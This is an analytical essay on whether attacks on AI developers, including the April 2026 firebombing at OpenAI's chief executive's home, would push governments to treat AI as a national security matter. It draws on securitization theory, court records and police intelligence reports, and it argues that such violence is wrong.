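# Would Attacks on AI Developers Lead Governments to Treat AI as a National Security Matter?

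## The argument and the attacks behind it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and a protest movement that takes them seriously, think that AI systems far more capable than people could kill everyone. The companies closest to building such systems are the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known. For years, critics have taunted people who fear extinction by asking why they aren't attacking the companies if they really believe it.

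Their usual answer has a moral part (attacking people is wrong) and a practical part (attacks would make AI more dangerous). One version of the practical part concerns governments. A state whose AI companies came under attack would, on this view, stop handling AI through ordinary politics and start handling it as a matter of national security. Scholars call this kind of shift securitization, the process by which an ordinary political issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Laid out in full, the argument runs like this:

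1. Someone attacks a developer, its staff or its buildings.
2. Officials present the attack as a threat to national security, and not just as one person's crime.
3. Those whose consent matters, such as legislators, courts and the public, accept that description.
4. The state responds. It may crack down on critics of AI, protect developers or take control of their decisions (absorption), put AI work behind secrecy rules, and hurry to beat its rivals.
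5. These responses make a catastrophe likelier than it was before the attack.

Any of these steps can fail. Prosecutors may charge an attacker only with arson. Officials may talk about terrorism without any legislature acting on it. The state may respond only by posting a police car outside an executive's house, which changes nothing about how a company trains its models. The whole sequence can therefore be unlikely even if each step is plausible. As an illustration, if each of the four steps after an attack has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 41 percent. At 50 percent a step, the chance drops to about 6 percent.

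That multiplication can underestimate or overestimate the harm an attack would cause. Some harm could occur without any government action, which makes harm more likely than the multiplication suggests. For example, a frightened chief executive might shut out outside auditors or rush a product before any official has mentioned national security. But governments may be heading toward secrecy and haste anyway, and an attack would be responsible only for the harm it adds.

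### The prediction and its restatement

The forum post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives an unusually full statement of the argument. It was online by 17 March 2026, more than three weeks before someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, so its claims count as a prediction. The post addresses consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results and might therefore think a little violence is justified if it saves the world, and it argues that the results would be terrible.

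The post gives eighteen short reasons, and the five-step argument draws on several of them. Governments would probably respond to violence with an "immediate reclassification" of AI safety, treating it as a danger to security and no longer as a question of policy, and decisions could then move from open forums to classified settings under defence agencies. Governments would gain a justification for surveillance and asset seizures. Payment processors, web hosts and venues would drop safety organisations. Laboratories would cite security to classify research, cancel external audits and strip whistleblowers of protection. Leaders who feared for their lives would speed up deployment, hoping that technological superiority would keep them safe. China's government, which tolerates no private violence, would stop dealing with any movement linked to it, ending the slim chance of a joint agreement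 with the United States.

Some of the post's claims are specific enough to check. "Immediate" is a claim about timing, and a cancelled audit or a closed bank account would leave a record. But the post offers no historical cases or probabilities. It presents nearly every point as "likely" and relies on the reader's sense of how governments behave.

The argument is also in tension with one of the post's eighteen reasons, that violence could not slow AI down because states already see supremacy in AI as existential and its development as a national security necessity. If that was true before any attack, a good part of the shift the post warns about had already happened, and attacks could cause less of it. This objection only partly applies, because the post expects governments to reclassify AI *safety*, meaning the campaigners and their concerns. A state could crack down on campaigners without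 changing how it treats the companies, or take over a laboratory without acting against protesters. People who use the argument often conflate these two outcomes, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One asked why it covered attacks on researchers but ignored attacks on property. The same reader said that small, loosely organised groups often do well against large states, and doubted that the stigma would spread, since mainstream climate activism seemed to come through radical environmentalists' sabotage without much damage. Another objected to the whole exercise because people who favour terrorism won't correct mistakes in the comments, so a bad argument against it will survive unchallenged. The post's author conceded the point. The author had asked two AI systems to look for errors, and one suggested setting out the best case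 for violence. The author understandably declined, fearing that someone would quote it out of context, but this meant the argument was not tested against the strongest opposing case.

After the firebombing in April, another advocate restated the case, arguing that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and lead to the securitization of AI, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder. In this version, AI itself becomes a security matter, and the harm to campaigners is separate. The advocate also read the environmental precedent the other way, arguing that a few arsons and some tree-spiking were enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language and make environmentalists in general look more extreme than they were. Both readings could be right, since a movement can keep its members and donors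 even if officials and outsiders think less of it.

### The attacks and the prosecutions

The first alarm came in 2025, when a former leader of Stop AI, a protest group with an explicit policy of nonviolence, disappeared after giving signs that he might intend violence against OpenAI. At least one fellow campaigner called AI companies to warn their security staff.

In the second week of April 2026, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported building data centres. In the following days, it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with AI. People object to data centres for many reasons, including electricity prices, so it is doubtful that this case belongs on the list.

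The attack that set off most of the debate happened on 10 April. In an affidavit, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (*Criminal Complaint*, 2026) alleged that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the affidavit does not name. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt.

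The alleged motive is very clear. According to Villalobos, the suspect was carrying a document he had apparently written. It discussed AI's risk to humanity under a heading about "our impending extinction", urged others to kill, and named executives and investors at AI companies. He had emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

Federal and state prosecutors both charged him, though not with terrorism. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), announced one count of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and one of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. (Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm.) California brought eight charges, including attempted arson and two counts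 of attempted murder, as Courthouse News reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The alleged victims of the attempted murders are Altman and a security guard at the house, and the state charges carry 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

Diamond Ward, his public defender in the state case, called the case "a property crime at best" and said that prosecutors were exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She described a history of autism and mental illness. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, saw no evidence of this and told reporters that the defendant "understood what he believed his mission to be", Courthouse News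 reported. The prosecution later complained in court that most of a doctor's report was blacked out, while Ward said that the defendant had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and had more than one diagnosis, according to Courthouse News.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. In June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and whom they suspected of being an accomplice, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). On 8 July 2026 a judge set the preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing a judge will decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. The court also heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama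 has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of prosecution. Ward said that the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being, and that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack.

Gunfire at Altman's home followed the firebombing. Like the shooting in Indianapolis, it counts as an attack on AI only if there is evidence that the motive was related to AI.

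The dispute over Moreno-Gama's state of mind matters beyond his sentence. Craig Missakian, the U.S. attorney, said publicly that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that its aim was to change public policy or to coerce officials. An attack by a man suffering from psychosis is weaker evidence of an organised threat to the nation than an attack by a man with a mission, a list of names and perhaps an accomplice.

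Some news reports left out Missakian's condition. The Associated Press quoted him as saying that authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism", without the "if", and Bloomberg Government wrote that the attack was already "being treated" as one. KVIA, a television station in El Paso, was more careful and said only that the suspect could face charges related to domestic terrorism. Many readers will therefore have seen a stronger claim than the prosecutor made. This slightly supports the argument, which depends on what the public and its representatives come to accept.

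The other official statements that week were mixed. In the U.S. Attorney's Office statement, Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders" and the companies that drive the economy. He was describing the industry as a national asset, as the second step of the argument predicts. In the same statement, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said only that violence has no place in disagreements over politics or technology. Jenkins went further, telling reporters that it would not matter whether the victim was a billionaire or "any average San Franciscan". Of the three, only Cobo used language resembling that of national security, and even he was announcing an ordinary prosecution.

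On the day of the attack, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned violence and intimidation of any kind, the Associated Press reported. PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, disclosed that Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". He had no role in the group. The connection is thin, but it let critics link a campaigning organisation to an attempted murder, and the prediction about stigma depends on links of this kind.

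Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler in the hope of deterring the next attacker. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and he asked people to tone down the debate rather than asking for a crackdown.

In October 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published an analysis by Riley McCabe, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, which examines the record of anti-AI violence so far and how new terrorist causes emerge.

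### Private violence and lawful force

Critics of the movement often reply that some of its leading figures favour violence themselves. They usually cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades and wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In TIME magazine in 2023, he wrote that states enforcing such a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Opponents have since misquoted this as a call to bomb data centres, as though he were urging individuals to do it.

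He argues for controlling AI through law. Under the treaty he proposes, the specialised chips needed to build the largest AI systems would be kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A government that built a secret data centre would face diplomacy first, and conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He accepts that this is force, but argues that it differs from a firebomb because people can predict and avoid it. He says it comes from a short list of known sources, under rules anyone can learn, and people who follow them have nothing to fear, whereas private violence may come from anybody, for reasons the victim could not have known about.

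Some readers have objected that states can be capricious too, and that force from outside the established government has sometimes been the more lawful kind. One cited Parliament's war against Charles I. The historical point is fair, but it gives little support to a lone attacker. Parliament, unlike a man with a petrol bomb, had members, procedures and a public claim to be upholding rules that the king had broken.

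Yudkowsky also has a practical objection to private violence that is separate from the five-step argument: he thinks violence would be useless however governments responded. He argues that a ban on superintelligence protects people only if it holds everywhere, because a system built in another country would be just as deadly. Companies replace executives who leave, and if one company fails, its rivals buy the chips it would have bought. He draws a comparison with people who feared nuclear war after 1945, who worked for agreements to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines, because that would not have slowed the spread. If he is right, violence would fail even if no official ever mentioned national security. The five-step argument also claims that violence makes things worse, and that claim needs its own evidence.

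His proposal for a treaty backed by airstrikes is also a form of securitization, since it presents AI as a threat to survival and calls for measures far outside normal politics. Securitization alone therefore cannot be what people fear. People who warn against violence mostly fear a narrower outcome, in which each government treats AI as a weapon to win with and hides the work from its rivals and its own citizens.

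The attack on Altman's home was wrong because people have a right not to be burned in their homes, whether or not the forecast about governments is correct. It was a family home, and prosecutors say a guard was there. Setting fire to it would have been equally wrong if Congress had ignored the attack or if the attack had slowed AI down. Some people in the movement have felt uneasy about long explanations of why terrorism would not work, because a listener may conclude that it would be fine if it did. Yudkowsky has rejected that inference.

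## How governments turn an issue into a security matter

The middle steps of the five-step argument closely follow an international relations theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. People who warn that attacks would "securitize" AI borrow the theory's main term.

### The Copenhagen School

Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, so scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. In the 1990s, scholars in their field were arguing over whether "security", until then mostly a military word, should also cover poverty, human rights and the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the Copenhagen scholars were wary of this because they thought the word put the state at the centre and invited responses that escape legal and political control. They therefore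 kept the old meaning, a matter of survival, and studied how an issue gains that status.

They answered that people turn an issue into a security matter largely by talking about it as one. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people can use words to act as well as to describe, as when someone says "I do" at a wedding. Calling an issue a threat to survival can likewise make it a security matter. Far more people die in traffic accidents each year than in terrorist attacks, yet governments have used terrorism, and not traffic deaths, to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

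The process starts when an actor with standing, usually a minister or another member of a political, military or economic elite, claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object. The referent object is the thing to be protected, often the state, but it can also be a religious community, an ecosystem or a particular industry. This claim is a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for extraordinary measures. Until then, the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people debate it under the usual rules. For example, an attorney general might tell Congress that attacks on AI laboratories endanger the nation and ask for power to detain suspects without charge. The move fails if Congress refuses.

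*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) quotes three conditions that the 1998 book gives for a move to succeed. The claim has to follow the "grammar of security", which means speaking of survival, urgency and priority over other business. The speaker needs enough authority for the audience to believe the claim. The alleged threat should have features that make it easy to present as one, which Wæver later explained as features people have historically associated with danger.

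A violent event fits mainly under the last condition, because almost everyone recognises a petrol bomb as dangerous, while few people would be alarmed by the sight of a data centre training a model. An attack can also help with the other conditions. The document that the suspect in the April firebombing allegedly carried named executives and investors, so an official could argue that more attacks were coming and that action was urgent. An attack also brings in FBI agents and prosecutors, whose judgements about danger the public is used to accepting. But a burnt gate is far from being a threat to a nation's survival, so someone has to argue that the attack amounts to such a threat, and the audience has to find the argument believable.

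Stritzel thinks the Copenhagen School neglects what audiences already believe. His example is organised crime in the United States, which officials built up into a threat to the whole country between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. They could draw on familiar images of Prohibition, Al Capone, and Hollywood gangsters with Thompson guns and Italian accents, and on an older religious suspicion of Chicago and New York as sinful cities. The main actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, long worked in the background by controlling the flow of information. If AI follows this pattern, a single attack will do most to make AI a security matter where it fits a story people already know. One such story, in which the country must win a technological race, was widely used well before April 2026.

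### The Paris School

Other scholars, known as the Paris School, think that security grows out of the daily work of police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and the companies that serve them, rather than out of speeches. Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) argue in *Security Practices* that these professionals often present their work as maintaining normal order, without speaking of emergencies, and that their routines and technology can have the same effects as a dramatic declaration. The changes also tend to last. For example, when a government brings soldiers into counter-terrorism at home, it changes the roles of the professions involved, and these do not simply change back when the alarm is over.

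*‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews several cases. Didier Bigo found that once the same officials handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking, the four come to look like one security problem, and other ways of seeing them, such as in terms of global inequality, are overlooked. Thierry Balzacq found that linking the European Union's police and border databases extended their reach and turned some of the staff who used them into security professionals. Tugba Basaran showed that states used ordinary laws to create waiting zones inside airports, even though the zones look like an exceptional measure. In a more recent article, Bigo describes official "lists of persons of interest" and argues that the categories of people under suspicion are growing to include everyone.

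After an attack on an AI developer, this kind of securitization might begin with a form. A police intelligence unit adds a category for anti-technology motives to its reports of suspicious activity. Company security staff start sending it names, and an analyst opens files on people who attended a protest. No minister has made a speech and no legislature has voted. (American fusion centers, where federal, state and local police pool intelligence, have circulated reports of roughly this kind on "anti-tech violent extremism".)

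This route skips two of the five steps, the public declaration and its acceptance. In the earlier illustration, leaving out those two raises the chance of the whole sequence from about 41 percent to 64 percent if each step has an 80 percent chance, and from about 6 percent to 25 percent if each has a 50 percent chance. But the route leads mainly to files, lists and shared databases, which analysts can use to make life hard for campaigners but not to take over a laboratory. The Paris School therefore makes the warning about surveillance of critics more plausible but adds much less support to the warnings about absorption and racing.

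### What an attack could securitize

An attack on an AI developer could lead a government to treat the AI industry as a security interest to protect, or to treat either AI's critics or AI itself as a security threat. An official could use the firebombing of 10 April 2026 to argue for any of these responses.

An official who wanted to protect the industry would stress what the country stood to lose, arguing that OpenAI is a national asset and that anyone who sets fire to it is helping a foreign rival. The acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office used somewhat similar language when he spoke of the nation's innovation leaders. Companies have already made related arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how they appealed to national security when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, wrote that policies favouring technological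 dynamism and open markets best served both economic and security interests. The paper argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible case against meaningful regulation. The resulting policies could include federal guards for data centres, secrecy about sites and staff, and exemptions from rules that might slow the companies down. Developers would probably welcome most of these measures, at least until the state made demands in return.

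Another official could use the same facts to present the attack as the product of a movement whose talk of extinction drives people to murder, emphasizing the suspect's document about extinction and his messages in PauseAI's online forum. This would be easier to argue if he had an accomplice, because a network looks more like a threat to the nation than one man with a psychiatric diagnosis. According to Maxwell, police were trying in June to identify a woman who might be one. The government would respond with informants, watch lists, terrorism charges, pressure on banks that hold campaigners' accounts, and perhaps a ban on a group. None of these measures would directly change how companies build AI, though they would leave fewer outsiders to object.

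A third official might condemn the attacker but share his fear, arguing that if a technology could kill everyone, private companies can't be left to develop it as they like. To protect the nation, the government might then classify the most capable systems, restrict exports and take control of developers' decisions. If it wanted to protect humanity as a whole, it would have to seek joint restraint with its rivals, an approach called macrosecuritization. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied the great powers' record with this approach.

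The first two officials could easily work together, and one speech could make the case for both. The third would restrain the companies that the first wanted to shield. An attack also seems a poor starting point for the third official's case, because it shows that somebody fears AI, not that AI is dangerous. A government that moved against the companies a week after a firebombing would look as if it had given in to the bomber. A government seems more likely to come to see AI itself as a threat because of something an AI system did or a rival state built.

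How governments securitize AI also depends on the country. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, concludes that the impulse to securitize AI is global but that each government acts on it through its existing institutions. In China, where officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development, this has led to comprehensive, state-centred regulation. The study also finds that securitization theory explains fairly well why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about what governments do afterwards.

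### When securitization is justified

Most scholars of securitization disapprove of it because it cuts debate short and frees officials from rules. Others reply that some dangers, such as climate change, are grave enough to need it. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd summarises her tests for when securitization is justified, which she modelled on the just war tradition.

Turning an issue into a security matter, or securitization, is just only if it meets five conditions. There must be a real threat to the survival or essential character of something. That thing must deserve protection, which ultimately means serving basic human needs. The people acting must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and securitization must have a better chance of working than less harmful alternatives. The measures themselves should address only the threat that prompted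 them, do as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. Once the threat is gone, officials must end the measures, ideally in public, and take steps to keep the problem from returning. They must end an unjust securitization immediately.

Passing the tests only makes securitization permissible. Floyd thinks it becomes a duty when ordinary politics has already failed to remove the threat. In *When is securitization morally required*, she describes securitization in other permissible cases as good but not required.

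Of the three officials, only the third might pass these tests, and that depends on how dangerous AI really is, which the attack does not help to establish. Individuals can be referent objects in Floyd's scheme, and the people at Altman's house may well have been in mortal danger. But police arrested a suspect the same day and prosecutors charged him, so ordinary criminal law offered a less harmful alternative. The survival of the AI industry was never in question. Putting a whole movement under surveillance because of one man who posted in its forum would fail the necessity test and probably the human rights test.

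Floyd allows private groups to securitize when a state fails to protect people from a real threat to their survival, and she counts civil disobedience and even sabotage among the forms this can take. Jessica Wolfendale, writing in the same symposium, argues that Black Lives Matter could qualify. A person convinced that AI will kill everyone might claim the same permission. Even if the threat is real, though, the attacker would have to show that violence was more likely to remove it than lawful alternatives, and Yudkowsky's point about rival companies counts against that. An attempt to kill people in their home would also have to meet Floyd's tests on conduct.

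Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that officials would apply Floyd's tests. The tests require evidence and careful comparison, which take time, but officials declare an emergency on the grounds that there is no time. Officials also tend to deny that they are securitizing anything, so they would see no reason to apply the tests. Loader would rather strengthen ordinary politics so that it can handle dangers without emergency powers. His objection seems right about the days after an attack, when fear is highest. It applies less to courts, journalists and historians, who can use the tests later to judge what officials did.

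### Criticisms of the theory

The audience is the vaguest part of the theory. Stritzel notes that researchers cannot always tell which audience counts or when an actor has persuaded it, and that the idea fits badly where the speaker is a dictator. Wæver has accepted that the term needs a better definition. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) discusses an example involving AI, the American efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Their success depends on several audiences at once, including European firms, voters and policymakers, and many of them have commercial reasons to resist.

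Several scholars have replied by distinguishing between kinds of audience. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal consent. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement gives someone the power to act. After an attack on an AI company, that audience would depend on the measure. Congress would have to pass a new terrorism statute and a judge would have to approve a wiretap, but a new category in a police database may need only a department head's approval. A poll finding that most Americans think AI's critics are harmless would therefore offer some reassurance that Congress won't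 pass such a statute, but almost none that police won't add the category.

It is also unclear what counts as successful securitization. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, shows that the 1998 book gives different answers. In one passage, securitization requires emergency action that breaks free of rules. In another, the actor need only argue the threat well enough to make such action legitimate, and in a third the audience alone decides. Democracies rarely suspend the law outright, so for them Floyd counts a measure as exceptional if it involves new laws or emergency powers to deal with the threat, or if the state uses its existing security apparatus on an issue new to that apparatus.

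Floyd then argues that scholars should not set the threshold for success at all. On her definition, securitization succeeds when a speaker identifies a threat that justifies a response, the speaker or a subordinate changes their behaviour, and the speaker justifies the change by pointing to that threat. She drops the requirements that the audience approve and that the threat be existential. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she calls cases with a threat claim and consent but no change in behaviour "merely" rhetorical.

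The choice of definition could decide whether the April attack confirmed the prediction. If police posted a guard outside an executive's house and said the country must protect its innovators, Floyd would count that as a successful securitization, but under the stricter passages of the 1998 book it would be ordinary policing. The stricter standard suits the five-step argument better, because a guard does little to make an AI catastrophe more likely. Floyd's own list of exceptional measures is a workable version of that standard, since a measure such as a new law leaves a record that anyone can check.

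For a forecaster, the most serious objection to the theory is that it predicts poorly. Boswell (2007), in *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11*, found that the attacks of 11 September 2001 mostly did not securitize migration in Europe, although many scholars had expected them to. British and German ministers linked terrorism to migrants in the first weeks, but from late 2001 the link almost vanished from debates on irregular migration. In 2002 France's interior minister, Nicolas Sarkozy, announced plans to give legal status to some migrants without papers. In Spain, most of the suspects held after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 were Moroccan, and about 200,000 Moroccans were living in the country without papers. Yet days after the bombings, the new prime minister announced a shift in migration policy away from security.

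Boswell argues that politicians do not always gain from fear. If they declare migration a mortal danger, voters will expect them to stop it, which no liberal state can do because businesses want workers and courts protect rights. Yet police and security agencies began using data on migrants to look for terrorists. The speeches that the Copenhagen School would look for mostly faded, but the use of databases grew much as the Paris School would expect. However, migration control served counter-terrorism, not the other way round.

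The parallel with AI is imperfect. The Madrid bombers were not campaigning about migration, whereas the man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly acted because of AI, so officials would find it much easier to link the crime to the issue. The United States also reacted differently from Europe, and Boswell notes that it clearly did treat its borders as a security matter. Even so, Europe's experience shows that attacks far deadlier than any AI companies have faced can have almost no effect on the debate about a related policy.

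Defenders of the theory have two answers to the charge that it predicts poorly. Wæver's early work treats declaring something a security matter as an act that can create its own circumstances, so earlier conditions cannot predict whether it will succeed. This position is coherent, but it means abandoning forecasting. Stritzel and others want to keep the theory useful for explaining real cases by adding the speaker's power and the audience's existing beliefs. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka concede that most such work still lists parts of the context without showing which of them affect the outcome.

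A forecaster can still use the theory to decide what to watch after an attack: who calls it a security threat, what they want to protect, whose consent they need, and whether any new law, power or use of a security agency follows. The Paris School adds police forms and databases to the list. But neither school estimates how often securitizing moves succeed, and researchers have mostly studied the successes, so counting published cases would overstate the success rate. An estimate for AI has to start from what governments did after militant campaigns against other industries, including those after which they did very little.

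## AI as a security matter before and after the attacks of April 2026

By April 2026 the United States had spent more than three years restricting China's access to AI chips on national security grounds, and police analysts had been circulating warnings about data centres for at least four months. Any effect of the attacks would therefore be a change from that starting point.

### Security language before the attacks

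Governments differed in how far they had gone in treating AI as a security matter. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* compares official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The researchers recorded which terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window in each text, then scored each pair by how much more often this happened than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 means that neither term appears without the other.

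In the European texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (with a score of 0.52), followed by "security" (0.32). The researchers conclude that the EU governs AI much as it governs machinery or medical devices, as a product that must pass an assessment before anyone may sell it. In the American texts, the closest terms were "robustness" and "reliability", and "security" ranked tenth. The researchers take this to mean that American officials saw safety as an engineering problem, to be managed separately in fields such as education, employment and finance. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the term closest to it was "stability". On this evidence, only China had made AI a security matter in its basic policy vocabulary.

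The American result deserves little weight, however. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall in only 15 windows, which is what a single use of either word would produce if the window moves one word at a time. (The European finding is much firmer, since "safety" and "health" share 715 windows.) Also, Joe Biden issued the American executive order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Finally, the scores cover only words near "safety", so they would miss an official who called AI vital to beating China but never mentioned safety.

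Talk of AI as a security matter was common in Washington before the attacks. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large AI models, arguing that the chips could strengthen China's armed forces. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents how such language spread in 2025. In January Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry and accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI to strengthen their militaries. In March OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy. The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July. *To Mitigate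 Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) lists the plan's three aims as faster innovation, more American AI infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security.

In the Copenhagen School's terms, many of these were securitizing moves that presented America's lead in AI as the thing to protect. They did not always persuade Congress, the audience that mattered. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but Congress did not enact it. Supporters had warned that without the ban the country would lose an arms race with China. In December Trump signed an executive order aimed at curbing state AI rules in the name of national and economic security, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. The order did not need Congress's consent. All of this happened before the firebombing in San Francisco, so the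 attacks cannot explain why American officials describe AI as a race that the country must win.

Europe offers a rough check on whether attacks change how officials describe a technology. In 2024 a German anarchist network called Vulkangruppe sabotaged Tesla's factory near Berlin and stopped production for several days, which Tesla estimated cost it several hundred million euros. In 2025 anarchists set fire to power pylons near a Berlin technology park and cut the electricity to tens of thousands of households for days. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes both attacks as part of a long series. The EU's policy texts from the same period still placed AI safety next to health, and sabotage by people hostile to technology had no obvious effect on their wording. This is weak evidence, because the saboteurs hit a car factory and power lines and the EU had drafted much of its AI law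 earlier.

### Police files on AI's opponents

American police were already taking an interest in AI's opponents before April. In December 2025, analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the alert the following June in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The analysts admitted that they had no specific information about any plan in the Philadelphia area. They relied on news reports and social media posts, including one person's wish to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the movement against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. They treated "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest and speech, as an indicator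 of risk. They also named three planned facilities where protests might happen and sent the alert to police agencies across the country.

The alert is close to what the Paris School would expect, because analysts applied an existing category ("domestic violent extremists") to a new set of people. It came four months before the firebombing, so the firebombing could not have caused it.

A much larger set of documents became public after the attacks but was not a reaction to them. In late May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished material from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, in an article also published as *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*. In one report, New York police intelligence analysts predicted that AI's effects over the next five years might fuel large protests that turn into "civil unrest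 and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED did not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public DHS or FBI guide to domestic extremism. A fusion center in western Pennsylvania listed foreign states, criminal groups and environmental extremists among those who might attack data centres. Gizmodo reported that several fusion centers were tracking town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centres.

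The date of these pages matters for the five-step argument. Only about six weeks passed between the firebombing and WIRED's article, a short time for agencies across the country to produce 1,000 pages and for a reporter to obtain them. The New York analysts also discussed an earlier case, that of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a small group with extreme beliefs about AI. Police arrested LaSota in early 2025, and prosecutors have charged three members of the group with murder. Most of the material therefore probably predates April, although some of it may not. Counting the documents by month would show whether the agencies wrote more of them after 10 April, which would be better evidence than their wording.

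Other events explain the shift at least as well as the attacks on AI developers. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and police and companies began to worry about the safety of executives in general. WIRED's article opens with "attacks on CEOs", in the plural, alongside data centre protests and fears about jobs. The killing may even have contributed to both the police reports and the firebombing. According to *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026), the man accused of attacking Altman's home had talked on a podcast months earlier about "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Thompson.

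Presidential policy is another cause. WIRED presents the new police effort as a consequence of National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, Trump's September 2025 directive on political violence. Local police have also followed the directive against people with no connection to AI. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reports that officers described a decades-old legal assistance group as part of a vast antifa conspiracy. In May 2026, after the firebombing, Sebastian Gorka, the president's counterterrorism adviser, published a strategy that continued the directive's approach and ranked violent left-wing extremists among the country's three main terrorist threats. The administration was already looking for domestic extremists, so it could have started looking among AI's critics without an attack on OpenAI.

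The attacks clearly led prosecutors to talk of domestic terrorism, though no terrorism charge followed. In June the FBI announced that it had broken up a plot to attack a cage-fighting event outside the White House with explosive drones. According to The National, the Justice Department listed opposition to AI data centres among the motives. Abrams describes a weaker link. She writes that an affidavit alleges one suspect had been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group whose complaints included the water that data centres use. If officials count links this loose, they will be able to report growing anti-tech extremism even if nobody attacks another AI company.

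### The claim of Chinese influence

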